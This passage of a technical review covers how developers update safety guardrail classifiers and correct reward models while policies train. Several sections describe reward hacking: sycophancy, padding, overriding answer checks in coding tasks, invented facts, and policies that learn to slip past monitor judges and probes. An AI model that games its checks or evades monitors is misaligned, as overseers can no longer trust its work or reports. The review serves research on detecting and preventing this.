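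Mo and colleagues tested the idea by introducing the five domains one after another and comparing RouteGuard with single Qwen3Guard models fine-tuned on each new domain in turn. The single models became worse at identifying categories of harm, while RouteGuard largely kept its performance. But at each step RouteGuard's router was retrained on a sample of 20 percent of the data from all domains, old and new, while the single models trained only on the new domain. We therefore can't tell how much of RouteGuard's advantage came from its frozen experts and how much from seeing old data again. A fairer test would give a single model the same sample.

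Another of their results suggests that the old data matters a great deal. A single eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard trained on all five domains together reached an average F1 of 70.5 percent across the 15 harm categories, compared with 71.0 percent for RouteGuard with a router of the same size. The two systems correctly classified conversations as safe or unsafe 89.0 and 89.2 percent of the time, respectively. One set of weights can evidently handle all five domains when it is trained on them together.

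RouteGuard had a clearer advantage on two datasets that none of the models had trained on. It judged safety correctly in 87.1 percent of cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the best fine-tuned single model. Separate experts also make updates easier to organize, since a team can train a cybersecurity expert without changing the others. These are good reasons to use separate experts even if they aren't necessary to prevent forgetting.

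### Updating an adapter after each new threat

AdaptiveGuard keeps one classifier and changes it through small LoRA updates. It first decides whether a prompt is unlike anything in its training data. If f(x) is the average hidden state for prompt x in the second-to-last layer, its distance from each class is

d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ],

where μ_c is the average for the safe or unsafe training prompts and Σ describes how those prompts vary. A difference counts for less along directions in which the training prompts already vary widely. In the best-performing version, a prompt counts as new if its distance from the nearer class exceeds the distances of 99 percent of the training prompts.

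Yang and colleagues tested this detector on 1,050 harmful prompts in ten disguised forms and 954 ordinary prompts. It found 95.5 percent of the disguised prompts, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it marked as new were disguised. The researchers then updated the classifier on the detected prompts, one at a time, and measured how many of 50 held-out prompts of the same kind it caught. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best result (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, updated with the same LoRA procedure, needed a median of four (range 4 to 44). AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and each update took 0.6 seconds.

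The test doesn't show whether the classifier learned to recognize the threat, which would be impressive after two updates of one example each. Every example in the updates was harmful, as was every held-out prompt, so a classifier that learned to block anything in an unusual form, or to block everything, would also get a perfect score. Ruling out these possibilities would require testing harmless requests in the same disguised forms, and the test included none.

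The researchers did check for forgetting, using 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in ordinary language. After the LoRA updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on this set was 85.2 percent. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, it was 80.0. They conclude that LoRA preserves old knowledge better. The second figure has a simpler possible explanation, however. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, flagging all 954 prompts gives

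2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 0.803.

Full fine-tuning may therefore have taught the classifier to flag nearly everything, a likely result of updating all the weights on harmful examples alone. The problem was less severe with LoRA, but adding harmless examples might have made full fine-tuning work as well.

In another test, Yang and colleagues updated one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten kinds of disguise in sequence. The copy caught every held-out prompt of each kind right after training on that kind. They take this as evidence that it remembers earlier threats, but they didn't retest the earlier kinds after the later updates.

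The detector is another weak point. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two new categories of harmful content written in ordinary language. The detector flagged none of the texts as unusual, so it never triggered an update. AdaptiveGuard's F1 was 18.8 percent on one category and 70.1 percent on the other.

### Retraining from a revised list of rules

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, retrains its classifiers from written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a list of restricted and permitted content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring dangerous chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and further steps paraphrase and translate them. The researchers then add harmless texts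 and fine-tune a language model on the whole set.

If a new threat appears, the developers change the list, generate new examples and retrain. Like OpenAI's policy-reading model, this method lets people state what they want in plain language. But Anthropic uses that text during training, so the finished classifier doesn't have to reason through a policy for each message. The same examples can also train other kinds of classifier.

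The list of permitted content is meant to limit false positives. The prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version for the same subject area, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74 percent. Another version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted list, but they also reset the thresholds, made the training examples more varied and switched to a smaller base model. They had also tuned the prototype to catch as much as possible, regardless of how much it refused, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the list.

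Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, show how much system design also matters. They replaced separate checks of the prompt and the answer with one classifier that reads both together, then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations of the chatbot it protects. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a fine-tuned language model for a second check. The table shows each system's compute use relative to the first system, the share of real traffic it refused, and the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found per thousand attempts.

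| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system uses much less compute than the others, and testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Its refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. They compare it instead with the 0.38 percent reported in the 2025 paper, which makes the drop look larger. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

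The probe also needed only about a quarter of the training data, and more didn't improve it. However, it reads the internal state of a particular chatbot, so developers need a new probe when they change that model.

### Six rounds of retraining in production

The most detailed account of repeated updates is of Sangfor's guardrail. The first version, v0, is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. It went into use on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, the company updated it with an automated system, SESG. Ming and colleagues describe six of the update rounds in detail.

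Two kinds of failure can start a round. One is a new way of disguising a harmful request. Sangfor's security staff find these through customer reports, internal tests and published research, then write a description and collect at least 30 examples. The other is a category of harmful content that the guardrail never learned, often reported by a customer such as a bank. SESG also looks for such categories itself by measuring how far each conversation x lies from the training data:

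s(x) = average of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))] over the 10 nearest training texts x′,

where φ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. A conversation counts as unusual if its score is above the 99th percentile of the scores for the training texts themselves. The system groups unusual conversations by similarity, and staff review any group with at least 30 members. Because the score depends on meaning, it can pick up new subjects in ordinary language.

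Once staff confirm a threat, three language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new way to disguise requests, the models apply it to both harmful and harmless requests from an existing collection, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every disguised request. AdaptiveGuard's training allows that shortcut. If the threat is a new category of harmful content, every harmless example covers the same subject as the harmful ones. In the gambling round, for instance, the harmful texts coach people in betting, and some of the harmless ones discourage it.

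Another language model checks the labels against instructions written for that threat. SESG then runs the current guardrail eight times on each example. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples. It also keeps up to one easy example for every two hard ones with the label that the guardrail handles better, and up to one for every four with the other label.

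In the gambling round, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Adding 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones brought the total to 2,740. Training on these gave an F1 of 98.6 percent, compared with 97.3 percent for all 4,000 examples and 90.1 percent for the hard examples alone. Selecting examples therefore reduced the amount of training data without lowering F1, but only when the selection included easy examples.

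Each round then trains a new model from the original base model, using all the examples kept so far and changing all the weights. SESG is therefore full retraining, even though it is mostly automated. If F1 on the new threat is below 90 percent, the system generates new data. It releases the model if F1 is at least 95 percent and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than five points. Otherwise it adds a stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which penalizes missing a harmful text more than flagging a harmless one.

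The six rounds covered three disguises, labelled A to C in the table, and three categories of content. The "before" score comes from the previous version of the guardrail. The last two columns show the largest drop, in F1 points, on any threat from an earlier round and on any of six general safety benchmarks.

| Round | New threat | F1 before | F1 after | Largest drop, earlier threats | Largest drop, general benchmarks |
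|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disguise A | 72.68 | 96.65 | – | 1.45 |
| 2 | False claims about territory | 24.62 | 98.98 | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 0.33 | 3.99 |
| 5 | Disguise B | 87.33 | 98.44 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| 6 | Disguise C | 68.67 | 97.00 | 0.83 | 1.13 |

The gains are large, with only small losses on earlier threats. Average F1 across the six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 percent for v0 to 86.8 percent for v6. The largest single drop was 3.99 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark in round 4, and later rounds recovered most of it.

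Some of these gains came from reducing over-blocking. With disguise B, v0 caught 97 percent of the harmful requests before the updates but also flagged 67 percent of the harmless ones. After round 5, the guardrail flagged only 1.7 percent of the harmless requests in that test. On the gambling texts, v0 had blocked too little, catching only 43 percent of the harmful ones.

Individual verdicts changed more than the small drops in F1 suggest. Ming and colleagues also tested each version on 500 harmful texts they made by reproducing a published version of disguise A. Judging by the F1 scores, the guardrail missed 26 of these after round 3 and 51 after round 4, even though the training data for disguise A was still included. F1 fell by only 2.7 points between those rounds. Retraining on all the old data prevented a steady decline, but each new model still made different mistakes.

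In round 5, ordinary fine-tuning lowered F1 on all four earlier threats by 1.5 to 2.0 points compared with the previous version. An extra reinforcement learning stage (GRPO), using the accumulated data, then recovered most or all of each loss and raised the score on disguise B from 93.5 to 98.4 percent. The release rule would have allowed larger losses, and because it compares each model only with the one before, the score on a threat could fall four points every round without breaking the rule.

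The experiment doesn't include a version of the same guardrail updated only on new examples, which would be the best comparison for measuring forgetting. Still, its results are consistent with those for RouteGuard. Single models got worse when Mo and colleagues trained them on new domains alone, while Sangfor's single model kept its skills when old examples stayed in the training data. Leaving out old data seems to cause more forgetting than sharing one set of weights.

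The case also does not prove that full retraining beats adapters. AdaptiveGuard scored lower than SESG on all six threats, even when Ming and colleagues gave it all the generated examples for the four threats its detector noticed. But AdaptiveGuard's standard version has less than a tenth as many parameters as Sangfor's guardrail. A fair test would update Sangfor's own model with LoRA on the same mixture of old and new data.

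The test sets also make the improvement look larger than it would be on ordinary traffic, because they include harmful texts that the deployed guardrail had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. The set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 texts. Ming and colleagues don't report how much ordinary traffic the guardrail blocks, so its false positives can't be compared with those of Anthropic's system.

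A normal round took about 16 hours, including two hours of human work and six hours of training on eight high-end graphics processors. The two rounds with reinforcement learning took about 24 hours. Updating the guardrail by hand had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. For a model this small, generating and checking the examples takes longer than training, so switching to an adapter would save at most a few hours.

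SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that came up in its first two months. The exception involved a language that the models generating the examples write poorly, and security staff took over after two failed attempts. Staff must still confirm each threat before a round begins. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the guardrail with misleading examples.

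## The case for correcting the reward while the policy trains

Users expose a guardrail's weaknesses after release, whereas a reward model's weaknesses appear while the policy trains, because training strengthens any behavior that raises the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing because doing so earned extra reward, and training collapsed. The developers could have prevented this with a patch or better data only if they had suspected apologies in advance.

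Some researchers conclude that one correction can't be enough. A patch or a round of retraining removes the faults that developers know about at the time, and the policy then has hundreds of training steps to find others. On this view, developers have to keep correcting the reward as long as the policy trains on it.

### Writing penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this idea with a method called Dynalize. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts half a point for each bad habit that a response shows:

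r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 · Σ h_j(x, y).

Here r_RM is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and h_j is 1 if the response shows the behavior that penalty j describes and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers the penalties active at training step t.

Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores, whether each one scored above the average for its prompt, and the current penalties. It looks for a flaw that high-scoring responses share and that makes them worse for the reader. If it finds the flaw in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a one- or two-sentence description. A further check discards the description if an existing penalty covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty.

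A smaller language model, the judge, then checks every new training response against the whole list. Dynalize drops a penalty after a training step in which no sampled response triggers it. The proposer runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it.

Under GRPO, a penalty for a habit has to begin before the habit appears in every response, because deducting the same amount from all responses to a prompt has no effect. If eight of the 16 responses in a group open with "Okay", a half-point penalty lowers those eight relative to the rest, but if all 16 do, their relative scores stay the same.

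### Results in counseling and fiction

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, with and without penalties. In clinical counseling, the policy writes the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. The MindEval benchmark rates the policy's conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and EQ-Bench rates the stories from 0 to 100. The late averages below cover steps 150 to 200.

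| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark average | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. A developer could recover much of the loss by stopping early. The best checkpoint from training without penalties scored 3.69 in counseling, closing two thirds of the gap between 3.39 and Dynalize's 3.84. In creative writing, early stopping would close about 60 percent of the gap. But choosing that checkpoint requires a trustworthy benchmark, and Dynalize's best checkpoints were better still.

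The habits that spread without penalties were often trivial in a single response. The share of counseling replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. By the end of training without penalties, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

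At the end of training, the average counseling reply from the policy trained without penalties contained more than four of the listed habits, by the judge's count, and the average Dynalize reply contained fewer than two. That is weak evidence of better counseling, because Dynalize trained its policy to avoid the habits on this list, as scored by this judge. The MindEval scores are more informative, though about half of the late gain came from one of the five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic and so overlaps heavily with the penalties. Scores on the other four criteria, including clinical accuracy, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

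GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the benchmark judge, which could have favored Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other language models rate the same counseling conversations. Their ratings showed late gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. The researchers didn't report the same check for the stories. The counseling comparison also rests on one training run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

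Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model had the earlier replies in its input when it scored the later ones, so it could have lowered its score for a fourth "Okay" in a row. When the policy trained on those scores alone, its MindEval score still rose and then fell, and the proposer found some of the same habits again.

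### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Dynalize produces a list of exploited behaviors and thousands of responses that show them, which can be used to train a better reward model. Baldo and colleagues used this data to test whether retraining the reward model would remove the need for penalties.

They worked only on counseling. In each new training pair, they marked a response that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model as better than a response that triggered at least one penalty on the same prompt. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model on the combined set. The original model got 78.48 percent of its test comparisons right, and the new one got 78.61 percent.

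Baldo and colleagues then trained a policy on the new reward model alone. The MindEval score again rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept climbing. When they ran Dynalize on the new reward model, it did better than training without penalties. The proposer wrote 15 penalties in that run, which they describe as mostly different from the 20 it had written with the original reward model.

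Some penalties are clearly new. One is for replies so short that they seem dismissive, such as a bare "Night." to end a conversation. Many of the original penalties targeted padding, so the retraining pairs may have taught the new reward model to favor brevity too much, a case of bias substitution. Other penalties are familiar. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name, and both lists penalize restating the patient's words before asking a question and explaining at length why an exercise works. Retraining seems to have exposed new faults and left some of the old ones in place.

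The experiment shows that a developer can retrain a reward model on the exploits from one training run, lose no test accuracy and still get a model that a policy can hack. It doesn't show that retraining always fails. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and their method of building pairs may have limited the benefit. The original reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so any of its biases missing from the penalty list could pass into the new data. Psychologists didn't compare the responses in the new pairs, though their judgments might have shown when an explanation or a second question was appropriate. The dataset and reward model are private, so other researchers can't repeat the test with better labels or more rounds.

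### Retraining between rounds of policy training

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied several rounds of RLHF. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model chose between them in place of human annotators. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on those choices, then trained the policy on the small model's scores. They used the large model's scores to check whether the policy had really improved.

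In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, this collapse did not occur with any of the tested ways of combining preference data. The gap between the small model's scores and the true ones narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

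Two design choices made the largest difference. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round also worked best. A policy that instead continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover in the third or fourth. Dynalize never restarts its policy, so it has to catch unwanted behavior before training entrenches it.

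These results come from a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million, with simulated preferences. Still, they suggest that Baldo and colleagues' single round is a poor guide to what repeated retraining can do. In each round, the policy's new responses add examples of the new faults to the training data.

The drawback is that every round needs new labels and more training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes frequent retraining from scratch as more effective than occasional retraining, but increasingly expensive. The team instead updates the existing reward model and policy a little after every 64 new comparisons. Combined with a method for choosing informative comparisons, this approach needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. These labels, too, were simulated, using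 a large reward model. The team measured how often that model preferred the policy's responses, not whether particular exploits disappeared.

Other methods update the reward model without new human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy and updating the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model from the responses it scores during training. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's current writing. But if the reward model scores apologies too highly and nobody outside the training loop flags the error, it's hard to see how the updates would correct it.

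### Searching for exploits before training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, don't wait for the policy to find the exploits. They train a separate language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model, and a small network, the Auditor, to recognize when it has cheated. The Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

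r + 0.5 · log A,

minus a penalty for straying from its starting point. It therefore gains most from responses that score well and fool the Auditor, and these become new training examples for the Auditor.

Not every high-scoring response from the Hacker is a cheat. To select likely cheats, Beigi and colleagues compare it with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and calculate

S = (1 − C) · G.

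G measures how far the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred response's score. C is a cosine that is close to 1 when the Hacker's response and the preferred response differ from the rejected one in the same direction. A large S means the score rose for an unusual reason.

They then freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on r · A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. Among high-scoring responses, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, which barely separated them. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine response with the average Auditor score keeps about 79 percent of its reward, and an exploit with the average score keeps about 4 percent. The multiplication is safe only when rewards are positive, because moving a negative reward toward zero raises it.

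The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a reward model that Beigi and colleagues retrained on the Hacker's responses.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
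| Coding answers that game the tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |

Retraining achieved 64 to 85 percent of the Auditor's reduction in each kind of hacking, but it reduced helpfulness far more. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the retrained reward model being a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks responses throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen during that training, so it is a one-time fix too, and the retrained reward model also scores every response. The difference is that the Auditor had learned against the Hacker, which kept adapting to it. A fairer comparison would retrain the reward model repeatedly against the Hacker.

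The study is therefore better evidence for searching for exploits than for correcting the reward continuously. An Auditor can also miss kinds of hacking it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy scored only 0.58 at detecting gamed coding tests, and one trained on length bias scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

### When the policy learns to fool the judge

Any method that penalizes hacking must detect it, and the policy may learn to avoid detection rather than stop hacking. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark from the MATS research program, tests this with a four-billion-parameter policy and coding problems with a loophole that lets the policy replace the function that checks its answer. Without intervention, the trained policy exploited the loophole 79 percent of the time.

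The benchmark compares penalizing a suspected hack, which lowers its reward, with screening it, which removes it from training. When the detector was always right, both nearly eliminated hacking without harming the policy's coding. With less accurate detectors, penalties stopped more hacking than screening did, but the policy learned less about coding because honest answers also lost reward. A language model used as a judge identified 67 percent of cases correctly before training but only about half during it. There were only three runs of each kind, and their outcomes varied widely.

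A larger follow-up with ten runs of each kind, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), was less encouraging. Most runs still ended in hacking under a simple penalty based on a judge or on a probe that reads the policy's activations. Artificial detectors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, with random errors, did at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training.

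The rewards in the coding task show why. A correct answer earns 3 points, code that runs earns 0.5, and the penalty for a detected hack is 3. If the detector catches 90 percent of hacks, a hack earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, each one earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

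Honest behavior earns more reward on average than hacking as long as the detector catches at least 75 percent of hacks. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn, but a real judge repeats its mistakes, so the policy can learn which hacks get past it and push the catch rate below 75 percent.

Replacing the judge may not help much. In three runs that trained a policy against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, lost 30 to 34 percent on the same responses. Stronger judges held up better. In two other tasks, Wong and colleagues combined a stronger judge with a lower threshold and easier training problems. In one of them, where the policy had learned to invent facts in biographies, the combination cut hacking by 86 points. They still conclude that no method eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

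Dynalize can retire a penalty that is still needed. If the policy learns to disguise a habit so that the judge misses it, the penalty appears unused, just as it would if the habit had disappeared. The proposer might detect the disguised habit and describe it again, but it reads only 32 responses at a time. The best sign that this wasn't widespread is that the counseling scores stayed high under three different benchmark judges.

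### A growing list and a moving target

Common habits became rarer under Dynalize but seldom disappeared, so their penalties stayed and the list tended to grow. Over 200 steps, the proposer wrote 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for creative writing. The list is a readable record of the changes, but the judge has to apply it to 512 responses at every step, and longer instructions give it more chances to make mistakes.

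Penalties can also add up. Despite the check for duplicates, at least four of the counseling penalties concern explanations of why a technique works. If all four were active, a reply that explained a breathing exercise in some detail could lose two points, even if the patient would have found the explanation helpful. Because each penalty is a fixed half point, its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, as with a fixed length penalty. Wong and colleagues found that weak penalties failed to stop hacking. When they doubled the weight of a penalty that rose with the detector's score, 40 percent of the runs ended with the policy answering almost everything wrong.

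Changing the reward while the policy trains can make training unstable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods for updating the reward model and policy together improved at first, then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Beigi and colleagues froze their Auditor partly to keep the reward steady. Dynalize limits the problem by adding at most one penalty at a time, and it applies the same list of penalties to all the responses that GRPO compares with each other.

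Changing the list during training can still cause the policy to return to earlier behavior. In creative writing, the proposer added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, wrote a similar one at step 30, and had to reintroduce the original at step 45.

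## Whether a fix survives new data and new models

A fix can stop working when users send new kinds of prompts, when a different policy generates the responses, or when the developer replaces the base model under the reward model or classifier. A fix that survives one of these changes may fail under another.

### New prompts and domains

Fein and colleagues found their length direction using grade-school maths answers, then applied it to RewardBench 2, which has much more varied prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2.

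| Reward model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 |

For DeBERTa, a direction learned from maths removed nearly all of the correlation. But DeBERTa's accuracy on these prompts was close to chance both before the edit (26.4 percent) and after it (24.2 percent), so there was little accuracy to lose.

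The correlation rose in the other four models, though only slightly in all but AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues expected a rise because these models had penalized long correct answers in maths, and the edit removes that penalty. But on RewardBench 2, long responses already tended to score higher, so the edit moved the correlation further from zero. Nobody knows what the right correlation is for open questions, where longer answers may well be better. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent, the largest drop among the four newer models, which suggests that the maths direction wasn't a perfect fit for that model.

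The hedging edit also affected RewardBench 2, where it changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated each response's uncertainty from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The ratings don't show whether the extra hedging was appropriate.

Fein and colleagues estimated a new length direction for the open-ended prompts in AlpacaEval. They had a small Llama model generate 64 responses to each of 293 prompts, then contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. This takes no human labels, but the longest responses may also be the most thorough, so the direction may contain some quality. They then used the edited reward models to choose among 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. In length-controlled comparisons with the unedited models' choices, the choices of four edited models won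 51.5 to 54.4 percent of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices won only 46.2 percent of the time, so the edit made them worse even with a new direction. The researchers didn't report how the maths direction would have done on these prompts, so the effect of reusing an old direction is unknown.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

BiasReducer, the method from Liu and colleagues that keeps a bank of edits for seven attributes, is designed for data that changes. The fairest test of its selection step compares choosing one edit for each dataset with using the best fixed edit everywhere. Choosing for each dataset changed the average gain from 6.6 to 6.2 points on RM-Bench Hard, from 10.1 to 15.7 on Arena-StyleConflict and from 1.0 to 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench. But JudgeBiasBench is already sorted into seven kinds of bias, so a developer should expect a smaller benefit on ordinary traffic, which isn't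 sorted.

BiasReducer needs few examples to select which edits to apply. With 100 unlabelled examples from each part of JudgeBiasBench, it made the same selection as with the full pool in 89 percent of trials, and with 200 it did so in 97 percent. A selection that matches the full pool's can still be wrong, however. The selected edits included the single most effective one in 86 percent of cases. The method can combine up to four of the seven edits, and four picked at random would include the most effective one 57 percent of the time.

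The attribute names also only loosely describe what the edits do. For one Skywork model, BiasReducer ranked the sycophancy edit highest on RM-Bench Hard, a test of style. The limit on lost accuracy, two percentage points, applies only to the original validation data, so an edit could reduce accuracy by more than that on a new dataset.

Liu and colleagues also provide the closest comparison of patching and retraining on the same new data. BiasReducer and the RRM-style fine-tuning learned from the same public preference collection, and neither used the preferred answers in the benchmarks. Averaged over five reward models, BiasReducer's lead depends heavily on the kind of prompt across the four domains of RM-Bench Hard.

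| Domain | Original (%) | RRM-style fine-tuning (%) | BiasReducer, up to four edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26.1 | 33.3 | 44.8 |
| Code | 32.4 | 35.7 | 43.7 |
| Maths | 40.9 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Safety | 84.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |

BiasReducer's lead over fine-tuning is mostly in chat and code. In maths the two methods are close, though the edits made InternLM2-7B slightly worse and fine-tuning made it slightly better. The comparison still favors BiasReducer, which had access to the benchmark's responses when it chose its edits. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether edits chosen on one month's prompts would still work on the next month's.

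### A different policy writing the responses

Reward models can react to the writing style of particular language models, so changing the policy can change the scores even if the prompts stay the same. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response y to a prompt x is of a language model m with

Δ = s_m(y | x) − median of s(y | x) over nine other models,

where s is the log-probability that a model assigns to the response, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes what makes a response likely under every model, such as common words.

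All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For responses typical of Llama-2-7B-chat, DeBERTa gave higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16, while Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower ones, at −0.21. The average strength across all pairings was only about 0.1. If all of a policy's responses share a style equally, its effect cancels out when the reward model compares them. The style becomes a problem when some responses have more of it than others, or when a developer mixes responses from two policies.

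A new policy can also produce responses outside the range of the data used to fit a patch. Huang and colleagues' length regression needs enough responses of about every length. If the old policy rarely wrote more than 2,000 characters and the new one often writes 5,000, the regression has almost no data on the longest answers. Refitting it takes seconds, but somebody has to notice that it needs refitting.

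Few studies directly test whether a fix survives a change of policy. Fein and colleagues fitted and tested their AlpacaEval directions on responses from the same small Llama model, so those results don't cover such a change. Liu and colleagues used one edited reward model to choose among answers from two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the chosen answers became less verbose for both. For retraining, Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds suggest that training on the current policy's responses helps, but they didn't compare retraining with a patch. A policy still training against the reward is a harder case than one finished policy replacing another.

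### A new base model under the reward model

A direction is a list of numbers defined for the activations of one network. If the new base model has a hidden state of a different size, the developer can't apply the old direction. Transfer is easiest between reward models that share a base, and Sun and colleagues tested this case with SteerRM. They found ten formatting features in one Skywork reward model and switched them off in five others built on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench's Normal split and overall.

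| Reward model | Normal: no edit | Normal: own features | Normal: Skywork's features | Overall: no edit | Overall: own features | Overall: Skywork's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 73.4 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| URM | 73.7 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| AllenAI, from the base Llama | 73.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| AllenAI, from the instruction-tuned Llama | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
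| Tulu | 73.8 | 73.6 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |

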